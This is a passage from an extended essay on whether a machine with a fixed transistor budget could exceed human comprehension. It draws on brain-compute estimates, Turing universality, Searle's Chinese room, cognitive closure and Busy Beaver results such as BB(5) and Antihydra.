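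| 10^17 FLOP/s | 71% | 1.4 |
| 10^21 FLOP/s | about 7,000 times the whole machine | 0.00014 |

By Carlsmith's best guess, human-level thought takes less than 1% of the budget. If Good was right that an ultraintelligent machine would cost twice as much as a human-level one, K would be under 2% of the budget. By Dettmers's estimate, the machine could still think like a human, but at one seven-thousandth of the speed, so a day's human thinking would take it almost 20 years.

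Memory is harder to fit. One arithmetic circuit can serve many synapses, but the strength of each synapse has to be stored separately. At 4.7 bits each, the strengths of 10^14 synapses would take almost five times the transistor budget, even with one transistor per bit and none for logic. A full wiring diagram would take much more, because identifying one neuron among 86 billion takes 37 bits. Sandberg and Bostrom's lowest storage figure, 5 × 10^15 bits, would take 50 times the budget.

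10^14 transistors probably could not hold a synapse-by-synapse copy of an adult brain, but they may not need to. Carlsmith points out that thousands of neighbouring neurons often vary together, so about ten numbers capture most of their activity. Some of this duplication may just protect the brain against unreliable cells, which a digital machine doesn't have.

A newborn's brain also starts from a much shorter description, the human genome, which holds no more than about a gigabyte, or less than 0.01% of the budget. The genome isn't a complete recipe, because it works only inside a living cell. Growth and experience supply the rest. A machine could likewise start with a compact learning program and write what it learned to blank disks outside the budget. It would need time and something to learn from, and fetching memories from a disk would slow it down.

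### Thinking 10,000 times faster

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who run the website If Anyone Builds It to accompany their 2025 book, calculated that a machine could think 10,000 times faster than a person even if it needed a thousand transistor operations in a row to match each neural spike.

The estimate of a thousand sequential steps is meant to be generous. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine hundreds of transistors representing the state of one neuron, and a signal whose strength changes at a thousand points along its path, each change depending on the last. They don't count the work of deciding whether the neuron should fire. They say there is no consensus on how many transistors this would take, but they would be surprised if it needed well over a thousand steps in a row.

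The calculation assumes enough hardware to run all these chains of steps side by side, but here the number of transistors is fixed. If running a brain takes 10^15 FLOP/s, running it 10,000 times faster takes 10^19, about 70 times what the 35-GPU machine can do. That machine could run one such mind at most 140 times faster than a person, and probably less because of delays in fetching data. A purpose-built circuit that kept most of its transistors busy could do better, but nobody has designed one that thinks like a human.

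Even a 140-fold speed-up would give a machine more than four months of thinking time for every day a person has. This should be enough to beat people of the same ability on any test with a deadline. But it would be what Vinge called weak superhumanity, and the machine's thoughts would still be of a human kind.

### Yudkowsky's forecast of 1998

Long before he wrote about the dangers of superintelligence, Yudkowsky thought AI would surpass humans fairly quickly once the hardware existed. In the 1998 email exchange among Finney and colleagues, he predicted that with computing power equal to a human brain and "the assistance of a Manhattan Project", he could have an intelligence with transhuman scientific and technological abilities running within five years. With much less computing power, he thought it would take ten. He expected the Singularity to follow between an hour and a year later.

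If he was right about what such hardware could run, K is at most the number of transistors in a brain-equivalent computer. But he offered little evidence. He said he believed the Singularity would happen because "I, personally, think I can do it".

Nobody gave him a Manhattan Project, so the forecast was never properly tested, but the hardware arrived anyway. By Carlsmith's figures, ten V100 chips, costing about $100,000 in 2020, provided 10^15 FLOP/s. The forecast left out the computation needed to find the software. A computer powerful enough to run an intelligent program may be far too weak to discover one. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image-recognition network that needs about 10^10 operations to classify a picture but took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as many.

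### Does more hardware make a new kind of mind?

*Plenty of Room Above Us*, a chapter of an online book about AI, argues that the human level is not a natural stopping point for intelligence, because skull size and energy supply limit the brain, while engineers can build machines as large as buildings or cities. A fixed budget of 10^14 transistors removes some of this advantage. How far a machine within that budget could exceed human intelligence depends on how much of the budget a human-level mind uses, and on whether the remaining transistors would add anything beyond more of the same thinking.

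The most suggestive evidence that it does comes from other apes. Herculano-Houzel (2012), in *The remarkable, yet not extraordinary, human brain as a scaled-up primate brain*, describes the human brain as an enlarged version of an ordinary primate brain. She says in Neuroscience News' *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region* that humans have 16 billion neurons in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. Gorillas and orangutans have about 9 billion, and chimpanzees 6 to 7 billion. Humans have about three times as many neurons in the whole brain as gorillas and orangutans, according to *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity*.

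The basic design seems to have changed much less. *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution* reports that the human cortex has the same layers as that of other apes and roughly the same mix of cell types. Yet humans can do algebra and build telescopes, and chimpanzees can't. If a two- or threefold increase in neurons produced that difference, another threefold increase might produce a similar gap between humans and a more intelligent system.

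The transistor budget might allow several such increases. The 35-GPU machine has room for more than four successive triplings if one brain needs 10^15 FLOP/s, but not even one if a brain needs 10^17.

However, neuron counts are a weak basis for this inference. In *The elephant brain in numbers* (2014), Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues counted 257 billion neurons in an African elephant, three times the human number. All but about 6 billion were in the cerebellum, so elephants aren't a counterexample if only the cortex matters. But long-finned pilot whales appear to have about 37 billion neurons in the cortex, more than twice as many as humans, and they have no technology. Where neurons are and how they connect must matter too.

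The step from apes to humans is a single case, and more changed than the number of neurons. *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution* describes an increase in the number and variety of cortical areas, so the human brain may be more than an enlarged ape brain. Differences among people don't suggest a sharp threshold in brain size. Carlsmith cites a finding that normal human brains vary as much as twofold in size, but nobody has found that the people with the largest brains have a different kind of mind.

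Culture could explain much of the gulf. In the 1998 exchange, Hanson pointed out that human progress sped up enormously over the past hundred thousand years while the brain's speed stayed the same. Damien Sullivan credited language, writing, money and law, which let people form large and lasting organisations. He also called paper a mental enhancement, because it frees the brain from having to remember everything. A person 50,000 years ago had much the same brain as a modern physicist but no algebra, so most of the difference between them comes from accumulated knowledge.

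The brain still matters. Chimpanzees raised in human homes don't learn algebra, so something about human brains lets people absorb and extend a culture. But that ability could be a threshold that humans have already crossed. If so, a larger mind would learn faster and consider more at once, but it might not have thoughts that people could never follow. The gap between apes and humans is a reason to take seriously a similar gap between humans and a larger mind, but it gives no good estimate of how much hardware would produce one, if any amount would.

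### What insects know about people

Even if the gap were as large as the one between insects and humans, people might still predict some of what the machine did. Finney used the example of butterflies to make this point. He thought the fair test of an insect's "understanding" was whether its instincts work on humans at the level of detail that matters to the insect. The instincts of lice, fleas and cockroaches work well enough for them to live off people, even though people want to get rid of them.

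This is a modest success, and it may not carry over to a new machine. Fleas' instincts evolved over millions of years of contact with mammals, and they don't help against a new insecticide. People would have no such history with a superhuman machine. But unlike insects, they can write down the machine's rules and work through its steps one at a time.

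## A person simulating the machine with pen and paper

Anyone with pencil and paper who can follow simple instructions could in principle do everything a machine with 10^14 transistors does. The main argument that no machine can be incomprehensible in principle starts from this fact.

The person numbers every wire in the machine and writes down whether each one is on or off at the start. She also lists every gate, with the numbers of the wires that feed it and the wire that it drives. For each NAND gate, she looks up the two inputs and writes the output on a fresh sheet. After the last gate, the fresh sheets become the current ones, and she starts again for the next tick of the clock. Memory cells are easier because most of them keep their old value.

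A person simulating the machine by hand, writing 3,000 symbols on each sheet, would need 33 billion sheets of paper to hold 10^14 bits of memory. The stack would be about 3,300 kilometres high. She could run the simulation without knowing what the machine was thinking about.

### Why one computer can imitate another

In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing set out to define what a clerk, then called a "computer", can calculate by following fixed rules. He described an imaginary device, now called a Turing machine, that has a finite set of internal states and reads and writes one symbol at a time on an endless paper tape. Some of these machines are universal. If the tape starts with a description of any other Turing machine, a universal machine can work out everything that machine would do.

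The Church-Turing thesis holds that a Turing machine can carry out any calculation that a person could do by following fixed rules. Nobody can prove this, because "following fixed rules" is an informal idea, but every serious attempt to make the idea precise has led to the same set of calculations. Many scientists also think that no physical object can compute anything a Turing machine can't. The hand simulation doesn't depend on this stronger claim, because a transistor machine consists of gates that anyone can work through. The stronger claim matters for extending the argument to brains, aliens or minds in general.

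### Aaronson's ceiling

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2008), in *The Singularity Is Far*, used universality to argue against the idea that future AIs will be as far beyond people as people are beyond dogs. He was responding to Ray Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*, much of which he accepted. He thought superintelligent AI was compatible with all the known laws of physics, but he had real trouble believing that people would be unable to comprehend it.

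His comparison was with finite automata, machines that have a fixed number of internal states and no tape. A finite automaton can check whether a row contains an even number of brackets, because it needs only two states, one for even and one for odd. It can't check whether the brackets match in rows of arbitrary length, because the number of brackets still open may exceed its number of states. A Turing machine can, because it keeps the count on its tape.

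Turing machines can compute things that finite automata can't, but giving a Turing machine a second tape, a bigger alphabet or a thousand processors working at once only lets it finish sooner, without letting it compute anything new. "There is a ceiling to computational expressive power", Aaronson wrote, and above a certain threshold every machine can simulate every other. He granted that a human who thought 10,000 times faster would be impressive, but said people could still understand what happened "by playing it in extreme slow motion". A day of such thinking would take 27 years to replay at human speed.

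A person could most easily follow a mind that differs from ours only in speed, which Vinge called weak superhumanity, by replaying it thought by thought. Computational universality doesn't guarantee that a machine's activity will make sense at the level of thoughts. It guarantees only that a person can simulate the machine gate by gate, which is vastly slower.

With unlimited time and paper, and a record of the machine's inputs, a person could work out everything the machine would do. Any machine made of transistors is therefore predictable in principle, provided she also has a record of any random numbers it uses. This argument only shows that she could predict the machine. Whether she would also understand it depends on what understanding requires beyond getting the right output.

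In 2008, Aaronson said that if forced to guess, he would expect human-level AI to take many more centuries or millennia. He has since changed his mind about the timing, and in *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI* he admits that even in 2019 he didn't expect language models like ChatGPT to exist so soon.

Aaronson's view of superintelligence has also changed somewhat. In 2008 he treated speed as the main advantage a superior mind would have. In *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, he defends the concept of superintelligence against the psychologist Steven Pinker, who considers it incoherent. He describes a mind that would exceed the mathematician John von Neumann in understanding and insight as much as von Neumann exceeded an average person, and says he doesn't mean "mere memory or calculation speed". His reply doesn't withdraw the ceiling argument, and the two positions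 are compatible, because von Neumann had insights that almost nobody else would have had, yet other mathematicians learned them from his papers.

### From computing to understanding

The science-fiction writer Greg Egan applied the same idea to understanding. In *Interview with Greg Egan* (2009), he says that humans have crossed a threshold that puts them on an equal footing with any other being that has mastered abstract reasoning. He says his 1988 Amiga 500 computer could do anything his 2008 iMac could, except respond to outside events in real time, if he had the patience to swap floppy disks all day. He suspects that something broadly similar is true of minds. If people met aliens from a billion-year-old civilisation, he says, they could understand whatever the aliens told them, "given enough patience, and a very large notebook".

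Egan is right to offer this only as a suspicion, because the theorem about computers doesn't establish it. The Amiga reproduces the iMac's output, but the question of whether it understands that output hardly arises for a computer.

One reader of the interview objected that earthworms also have neurons and sensors, so by the same reasoning they should be able to understand people. But earthworms fall below Egan's threshold because they can't read a rule, apply it reliably and write down the result, so they can't use a notebook to make up for their small brains. A second reader raised the more serious objection that conscious understanding may require holding many parts of a thing in mind at once, and a notebook shows them only one page at a time.

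In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, the physicist David Deutsch (2019), a founder of quantum computing, states the conclusion without Egan's hedge. He argues that all thinking is a form of computation and that any universal computer can emulate any other, so "human brains can think anything that AGIs (artificial general intelligences) can". The two would differ only in speed and memory, and technology could make those equal. He also says there would be no way to prove what an AGI will never think without running it, so on his view an AGI would be comprehensible but unpredictable in practice.

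Deutsch's claim is about thinking as well as computing. He reserves the word "thinking" for processes that create explanations and, following the philosopher Karl Popper, holds that they all work by guessing and then criticising the guesses. In passages from his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, reproduced in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, he calls a being that can do this without limit a universal explainer. He thinks humans became universal explainers in a single jump, and that any true AI would be one too.

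He uses this to answer the astronomer Martin Rees, who suggested that parts of reality might be beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. Deutsch replies that if brains lack only speed or memory, people can use computers, as they have used pencil and paper for centuries. If the claim is instead that no amount of extra equipment would help, he thinks it amounts to saying that the world can't be explained, and he compares it to belief in the supernatural.

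In the interview *David Deutsch*, Dwarkesh Patel questioned this by pointing to differences among people. He said that between 21% and 24% of American adults scored in the lowest band of a national literacy survey, meaning they couldn't find the expiry date on a driving licence or add up a bank deposit slip. He asked whether they could explain quantum computing. Deutsch said yes, apart from people with serious brain defects. He said the others lacked the right "software", by which he meant knowledge, habits and interests, just as an English speaker might not know Mandarin because they never wanted to learn it enough to study it. Patel replied that identical twins raised apart have very similar IQ scores, which suggests that differences in the brain matter. Deutsch thought that some unmeasured difference in how parents treat children could explain the correlation, though he had no specific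 candidate.

Deutsch also said he would guess that an ape could have a fully human intellect if somebody rewired its neurons in enough detail. This makes his position more consistent but less impressive. If an ape counts as able to understand algebra because a surgeon could turn it into something that does, then "humans can understand anything" may mean only that humans could become something else that understands it. The same applies to his proposal to speed up the brain or enlarge its memory. Whether a machine is beyond present-day humans depends on what people can understand with their own brains and external tools.

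Patel's argument about literacy matters less to that case, because a group of people could together understand the machine even if Deutsch is wrong about most individuals.

### How slow the slow motion would be

If every transistor switches a billion times a second, one second of the machine's time contains 10^23 switching events. A person who works through one event per second, without ever sleeping, needs

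10^23 seconds ÷ 3.16 × 10^7 seconds per year ≈ 3.2 × 10^15 years,

which is about 230,000 times the age of the universe.

In a real chip, most transistors don't switch in any given cycle. A gate's output can change only if one of its inputs has changed, so the person can list the wires that have just changed and work out only the gates those wires feed. If only 1% of the transistors switch per cycle, the job takes a hundredth of the time, or about 2,300 times the age of the universe.

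She could save much more time by working with whole arithmetic operations. A lookup table with 256 entries would give her the product of any two four-bit numbers, and one operation a second would be fast but plausible. She couldn't work nearly that fast with 16-bit numbers, so the times given for them underestimate how long she would need. The table compares the possibilities, including the 35-GPU machine and a human brain.

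| What the person works through | Steps in one second | Time needed at one step per second | Compared with the age of the universe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 transistors, all switching every cycle | 10^23 | 3.2 × 10^15 years | 230,000 times |
| 10^14 transistors, 1% switching per cycle | 10^21 | 3.2 × 10^13 years | 2,300 times |
| 35-GPU machine, four-bit arithmetic | 1.8 × 10^18 | 57 billion years | 4 times |
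| 35-GPU machine, 16-bit arithmetic | 1.4 × 10^17 | 4.4 billion years | one third |
| One human brain, by Carlsmith's best guess | 10^15 | 32 million years | 0.2% |

In the first case, a person would need 3.2 million years to simulate one clock tick. If all 8 billion people on Earth shared the work and lost no time passing papers around, they would still need about 400,000 years to simulate one second of the machine's time. With 1% of the transistors switching, they would need about 4,000 years.

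These numbers rule out hand simulation as a practical method, but they don't show that the machine is incomprehensible in practice. Simulating one second of a toddler's brain would take 32 million years, as the last row of the table shows, yet parents understand toddlers fairly well. Nobody understands another person by tracing their neurons, and if people ever come to understand a machine with 10^14 transistors, they won't do it by tracing its gates.

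### Following the steps without understanding them

The philosopher John Searle described a similar hand simulation in 1980 and drew the opposite lesson from it. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a book of rules for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he uses the rules to produce answers so good that they take him for a native speaker, though he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese.

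Searle wanted to show that running a program is never enough to produce understanding. Many philosophers reject this. A common reply is that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rules and the paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do everything in his head, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply say that his head would then contain two minds, one of which understands Chinese.

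Searle and most of his critics agree that the man in the Chinese room learns nothing about what the characters mean. So being able to simulate a machine doesn't mean a person could understand it, and the argument about incomprehensible machines doesn't depend on settling the rest of their dispute. If the machine is brilliant at physics, a person simulating it by hand may spend 10^15 years producing its discoveries without learning any physics.

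A participant in the discussion of Deutsch's book says that in kindergarten he could have learned to carry out every logical operation a computer uses, but he still couldn't have grasped what group theory, the mathematics of symmetry, implies for the physics of semiconductors. He wouldn't have known why he was doing any of the operations, and if he had forgotten a step, he couldn't have worked it out again.

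Deutsch has a partial defence, because he distinguishes a universal computer from a universal explainer. On his view, the person at the desk can follow the rules, but she can also guess what they are for and test her guesses, as archaeologists did with Egyptian hieroglyphs. This explains how understanding might come about much better than rule-following does, but the computer theorem doesn't support the claim that such guessing will always succeed. Searle's example therefore leaves open the possibility that a machine could be incomprehensible in the strongest sense, even to someone with unlimited time and paper. It doesn't show that any actual machine is, and the child in the example did grow up to understand group theory.

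### Yudkowsky's semantic primitives

Some writers accept universality but consider it irrelevant. In *Re: Singularity-worship*, a message to an email list, Yudkowsky (1996) defined a mind's intelligence by its "semantic primitives", the ideas it takes in as single, simple units. A smarter mind has bigger units. A mind's ability to work things out, or to understand them when they are explained, depends on how many of these units it can combine.

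He then imagined a step he called a Perceptual Transcend, in which the complicated structures of one generation of minds become the simple units of the next. After one such step, a mind could take in all human knowledge in a single flash, as a person now takes in a picture. He thought that a large amount of computing power would be enough to bring this about. The resulting minds would have primitives that human brains could "only simulate through billions of years of labor", and he called Turing-equivalence "practically irrelevant".

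Yudkowsky's figure is in the right range for the 35-GPU machine, whose arithmetic would take a person between 4 and 57 billion years for each second the machine runs. But he also conceded that humans could do the simulation, so on his account the new minds are incomprehensible only in practice. He left open whether any qualitatively new kind of thought would appear, and said he had invented the Perceptual Transcend in about thirty seconds.

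His description also suggests that people might catch up by unpacking the new units, if these are old structures packed together. Suppose each idea consists of seven simpler ones, and each of those of seven more, for twelve levels. The idea at the top then contains 7^12, or about 14 billion, of the simplest pieces, and going through them at one a second would take 440 years. Students instead learn each new concept once and then use it as a unit, so a chemist doesn't go back to protons and electrons every time she thinks about water. A person could learn all the concepts if the same few thousand keep recurring at every level, but not if all 14 billion pieces are different.

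Twelve years later, Yudkowsky made the stronger claim in *Complex Novelty* (2008) that some insights can't be understood at all without a brain of sufficient size and design. He added that humans are not at the maximum and that there probably isn't one. Such insights would be incomprehensible in principle, at least to a brain that stays human. Yudkowsky named Egan as someone who seemed to believe the reverse, but he said the subject was too deep to explore in that post and gave little argument for his own view.

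*Complex Novelty* uses the Rubik's Cube as its main example. A person who solves one may discover several deep ideas, such as a sequence of moves that swaps a few pieces and leaves the rest alone. Yudkowsky was willing to bet that nobody could train a chimpanzee to solve the cube, let alone to understand those ideas. He is probably right, but Egan could accept the whole example, since both agree that there is a threshold between chimpanzees and people. They disagree about whether there is another one above people, and no experiment with chimpanzees can settle that.

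The cube also illustrates a weaker point that both could accept. Yudkowsky says it is easier to invent group theory after solving a Rubik's Cube, because some insights depend on earlier ones. A machine could therefore be far ahead of people just because it had more of the earlier insights. People could still catch up if the machine or somebody else taught them those insights in the right order.

### Are people a weaker kind of machine?

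The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has tried to use the theory of computation to refute Aaronson's conclusion. In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he defines a decision as incomprehensible if no human could completely understand any fully accurate explanation of it. He argues that a superintelligence would make such decisions.

One of Yampolskiy's arguments uses the same hierarchy of machines as Aaronson's. Finite automata can't do everything that more powerful machines can, and he argues that people in practice belong to a more restricted class than unlimited Turing machines. Human short-term memory holds about seven items, and a machine that could hold a trillion would appear to have infinite memory by comparison. People would fail to understand some of its explanations for the same reason that a finite automaton fails at matching brackets.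 But he concedes that humans and the machine are in the same class in theory, "given infinite time", so this argument, like Yudkowsky's of 1996, is about incomprehensibility in practice.

The comparison between people and finite automata is weaker than it looks. A Turing machine differs from a finite automaton in having a tape, and a person with a notebook has one too. People have used writing to make up for their limited memory for about 5,000 years. A machine with 10^14 transistors and no outside storage is itself a finite automaton, although an enormous one.

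A finite amount of paper is enough to record the state of a machine of fixed size, and people will run out of time long before they run out of paper. Several participants in the Deutsch discussion object that only a computer with infinite memory is truly universal, and that limited memory therefore limits what a mind can understand. Another answers that people can make more memory whenever they need it, which is closer to the truth for such a machine.

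Yampolskiy also argues that a human mind has a finite number of possible states, that some minds have many more, and that a mind can't fully represent another with more states than it has. But a machine with 10^14 transistors can store at most about 10^14 bits, and by the estimates that Carlsmith cites, the synapses of a human brain could store nearly five times as many. Most of that capacity is presumably in use, but the argument is about possible states, and by these estimates the brain has more. The argument also sets an odd standard for comprehension, since anyone who knows how a memory chip works understands it without being able to recite the trillions of bits it holds.

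His most interesting argument is that a useful explanation has to be shorter than the thing it explains, and some things can't be shortened. There are 2^N strings of N bits but only 2^N − 1 shorter strings, so at least one string of every length has no shorter description. Fewer than one in 500 strings can be shortened by ten bits or more.

He gives the example of a program that uses a hundred facts about an applicant to decide on a loan. If it reports only the two most important facts, the explanation is inaccurate, because the other 98 might have changed the decision. An explanation that included all hundred facts and every weight in the program's network would be accurate, but the applicant would learn nothing from it.

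The counting argument is mathematically sound, but it applies to strings picked at random, and a machine that does well on problems it has never seen can't be a random string. It must have found some pattern, so something about how it works can be described more briefly than by listing its answers. Yampolskiy's argument also depends heavily on his demand for complete accuracy. An engineer can explain why a bridge stands up without mentioning every bolt. Still, a machine that relies on a million weak patterns at once, with no small group of them dominant, would fit his description well. An accurate account of it would be too long for one person to follow, and a short one would leave out most of what makes it perform well.

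### How explanations get shorter

People seldom have to follow a calculation step by step, which is the most useful reply to these practical objections. Adding up the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000,000 at one addition per second takes more than 11 days. But a person who notices that the numbers form 500,000 pairs that each total 1,000,001 (1 + 1,000,000, 2 + 999,999 and so on) has the answer in a minute. She also understands the sum better than someone who added every number, because she can see what would change if the list stopped at 2,000,000. Better concepts both shorten the work and deepen understanding. People can preserve those concepts in writing and use software for the remaining steps.

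In *What If We Had Bigger Brains?*, the computer scientist and physicist Stephen Wolfram uses the term "computational irreducibility" for processes that have no general shortcut, so the only way to learn the result is to run every step. He argues that any such process contains "pockets" of regularity where shortcuts exist, and that brains work by finding and using these pockets. A bigger brain might hold more of them in mind at once and so model the world more precisely.

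This helps narrow down what could be beyond people. If a process is irreducible, a superhuman machine has no shortcut either and must run the steps to get the result, which people can also do with an ordinary computer. Its advantage in insight would have to come from regularities that it has found and people haven't, and a regularity can have a short description.

But there may be a great many concepts to learn. Wolfram notes that human languages have about 30,000 common words each, while today's neural networks can easily contain millions of "emergent concepts", most of which have no name. A person who mastered ten new concepts a day would need about 270 years to learn a million. A thousand specialists could divide them up and finish in a few months, although none of them would understand the whole system. Whether that counts as comprehension depends on whether the concepts can be separated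 into fields, as the engines and wings of an airliner can. If every concept matters to every decision, dividing up the work won't help much.

Wolfram doesn't think universality answers the question. Brains do something more limited than computation in general. Ours have a fixed number of neurons and a working memory of perhaps five to seven items, so bigger ones might have abilities that ours lack. He thinks a much larger brain might look to people like the irreducible processes they see in nature. But he thinks the general concepts of computation make it more plausible that people could discuss such a mind meaningfully.

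A large organisation could at least read the machine's description. As text, its 10^14 bits would be 12.5 trillion characters. One person reading 1,500 characters a minute, day and night, would need about 16,000 years, so 50,000 people working eight-hour days could read it in a year. Understanding it could still take far longer, because an explanation of why a machine works can be longer than the machine's description.

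### Concepts that people might be unable to form

An intelligence could also be incomprehensible in principle for a reason unrelated to the number of steps. The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, from mysteries, which they are not. He liked the example of a rat in a maze that requires a right turn at every prime-numbered fork. Rats can learn many mazes, but no amount of training will teach them this one, because they can't form the concept of a prime number. Chomsky saw no reason why humans shouldn't have similar limits. He argued that children learn language so quickly because their brains are built to consider only certain kinds of grammar, and that the structure that makes some things easy to learn must put others out of reach.

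In 1989 the philosopher Colin McGinn defined a mind as cognitively closed to a property if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to grasp that property. Closure depends on the mind, so a monkey may be able to grasp a property that a rat cannot. McGinn thought that humans are closed to whatever property of the brain explains consciousness. People know consciousness through introspection and the brain through observation. Neither method reveals both, and McGinn argued that no concept drawn from either could connect consciousness to the brain. The property would still be a natural one, and a different kind of mind might find it obvious.

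The physicist David Wolpert argues in *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?* (2022) that human cognitive abilities are extraordinarily limited. He asks whether human mathematics is deeply limited too, since people ultimately formulate it in human language. If it is, better notation and bigger computers won't help, because they extend a system that is already too narrow.

Universality doesn't refute McGinn's claim that humans can't explain a certain property. A patient enough person could simulate a mind that has the concept needed to explain it and still not acquire that concept, like the man in Searle's Chinese room, who follows rules for answering in Chinese without understanding the language. Deutsch's charge of supernaturalism doesn't quite answer McGinn either, because McGinn doesn't claim that nothing could explain the property.

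Deutsch gives a better reply in his interview with Patel. If a mind needs special hardware to grasp some concept, that hardware must be a kind of computer, so engineers could build an artificial version and connect it to a person's brain. People with the implant could then grasp the concept, but this would mean that people without it could not, which is what McGinn and Chomsky claim.

The philosopher Donald Davidson argued in 1974 that nobody could have good reason to call something a language, or a way of thinking, if it were completely untranslatable into their own. His argument makes a totally incomprehensible intelligence hard to believe in. But test results could show that a machine is superhuman without anyone translating its thoughts, and those thoughts could be partly translatable, with important gaps.

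Cognitive closure lacks evidence. Nobody can give an example of a concept that humans can't form, and an unsolved puzzle may just need a better idea. Undergraduates now learn many scientific concepts that once defied everyone's intuition, such as curved space and quantum superposition. That is some reason for optimism, but the sample is biased because it can only include ideas that somebody managed to form.

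McGinn's own example, consciousness, also has limited bearing on the machine. If he is right, people might never know whether a machine with 10^14 transistors is conscious, or why, but they could still explain completely how it proves theorems. Engineers can also, in principle, read the state of every wire in its circuits. A closed concept would have to make sense of all this activity at a higher level, and people would have to be unable ever to form it, even with the full record and instruction from the machine.

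## Small Turing machines whose behaviour mathematics cannot settle

A machine needs very little hardware to behave in ways people cannot predict. Some Turing machines, which are imaginary computers with an endless tape, have rules that fit into 60 bits, yet nobody can tell whether they will ever stop. These machines have no useful abilities.

### The Busy Beaver function

The whole design of a Turing machine is a table of rules. For each internal state and each symbol the machine may read, the table gives the symbol to write, the direction to move along the tape and the next state. This table describes a machine with two states, A and B:

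| State | If it reads 0 | If it reads 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | write 1, move right, go to B | write 1, move left, go to B |
| B | write 1, move left, go to A | write 1, move right, halt |

The machine starts in state A on a tape full of 0s. It writes a 1 and moves right, then writes another 1 and moves left. Now in state A on a 1, it moves left onto a 0, writes a third 1 and moves left again. It writes a fourth 1, moves right, reads a 1 in state B and halts on its sixth step.

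There are 6,561 possible instruction tables for a two-state machine that uses the symbols 0 and 1. Started on a blank tape, some of these machines run forever, and the rest halt within six steps. The Busy Beaver number BB(n) is the largest number of steps that any such machine with n states takes before it halts, so BB(2) = 6.

The mathematician Tibor Radó introduced the function in 1962 as a simple example of one that no algorithm can compute. Anyone who knew BB(n) could find out whether an n-state machine ever halts by running it for BB(n) steps, because a machine still running after that will never halt. An algorithm for BB would therefore solve the halting problem, the problem of deciding for every program whether it eventually halts. Turing had proved that no algorithm can do that.

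### How people settled BB(5)

No algorithm gives every value of BB, but people can work out particular values. BB(3) is 21 and BB(4) is 107. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. A year later Allen Brady, who had proved the value of BB(4), predicted that nobody would ever prove this to be the record.

*Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes how that value was proved. Tristan Stérin started an online project in 2022 to find a proof. Hundreds of people joined the discussions, and most contributors had no academic affiliation. In spring 2024 a participant known as mxdys released a complete proof in Coq, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument. The record machine had been discovered 35 years earlier.

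There are about 16.7 trillion five-state machines, but many differ only in the names of their states or in rules they never use. The proof fills in each rule only when a machine first needs it, which leaves 181,385,789 cases. The halting machines were easy, because a computer could run them to the end. For the others, contributors wrote "deciders", programs that recognise particular kinds of endless behaviour. Most deciders look for a set of tape patterns that includes the starting tape, contains no halting pattern, and is closed, meaning that no step of the machine leads out of it.

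No decider could settle thirteen of the machines, so they needed individual proofs. One of them falls into a repeating loop only after more than 5 × 10^51 steps. Another needed a Coq proof almost 7,000 lines long. Yet the rules of a five-state machine fit into 50 bits, because there are only ten entries, each with one bit for the symbol, one for the direction and three for the next state.

### Antihydra

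Nobody knows the value of BB(6), but BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* states that it is greater than 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8. Here 10↑↑8 is a tower of eight tens, each the exponent of the one below. Its value is the height of a second tower of tens, whose value is the height of a third. Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math* (2025) notes that such numbers are physically impossible to write out in standard notation.

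According to BusyBeaverWiki, about 1.46 million six-state machines were undecided in May 2023. By 30 October 2026, 608 remained, counting as one any machines that must share the same outcome. Almost half of the 1,094 that remained in June 2026 were settled in the next four months, and BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026) attributes much of September's progress to AI solvers.

One of the hardest machines left to settle is Antihydra, which researchers singled out in June 2024. Its rules fit into 60 bits. It keeps two numbers on its tape, a main number that starts at 4 and a score that starts at 0. In each round, the score goes up by 2 if the main number is even and down by 1 if it is odd. The main number then increases by half its value, rounded down, plus 2. The machine halts if the main number is odd while the score is 0.

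The main number runs 4, 8, 14, 23, 36, 56, while the score runs 0, 2, 4, 6, 5, 7. If even and odd numbers keep appearing about equally often, the score will rise by an average of half a point per round. It should then drift away from zero and the machine should run forever, but nobody has proved that it will.

AI has found more machines like this. *At the Limits of Computability* (Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Google DeepMind that simulates a machine, conjectures a short arithmetic rule for its behaviour and proves the rule in Lean, another proof checker. The system found exact rules for eleven six-state machines that had no published analysis, but it is still unknown whether those machines halt.

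A patient twelve-year-old could learn everything Antihydra does in a round. But people still lack a theorem about the odd and even numbers in its sequence, and further study of the machine's design seems unlikely to produce one.

### Machines that ZFC cannot settle

A Turing machine can be built to halt only if some famous conjecture is false. A 25-state machine searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, so it runs forever exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true. In September 2026 Joseph Shunia presented a 120-state machine that halts only if the Riemann hypothesis is false. According to thezvi's newsletter *AI #196*, Claude and Levent Alpoge have since proved the hypothesis, so Shunia's machine never halts.

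For some Turing machines, the usual axioms of mathematics cannot prove whether the machine ever halts. These axioms, called ZFC, are enough to derive nearly all of ordinary mathematics. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. A Turing machine can be built to check every possible ZFC proof in turn and halt if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. If ZFC is consistent, this machine runs forever, but ZFC cannot prove that it does, because such a proof would also prove that ZFC is consistent. ZFC cannot prove that the machine halts either, unless its axioms lead to a false conclusion.

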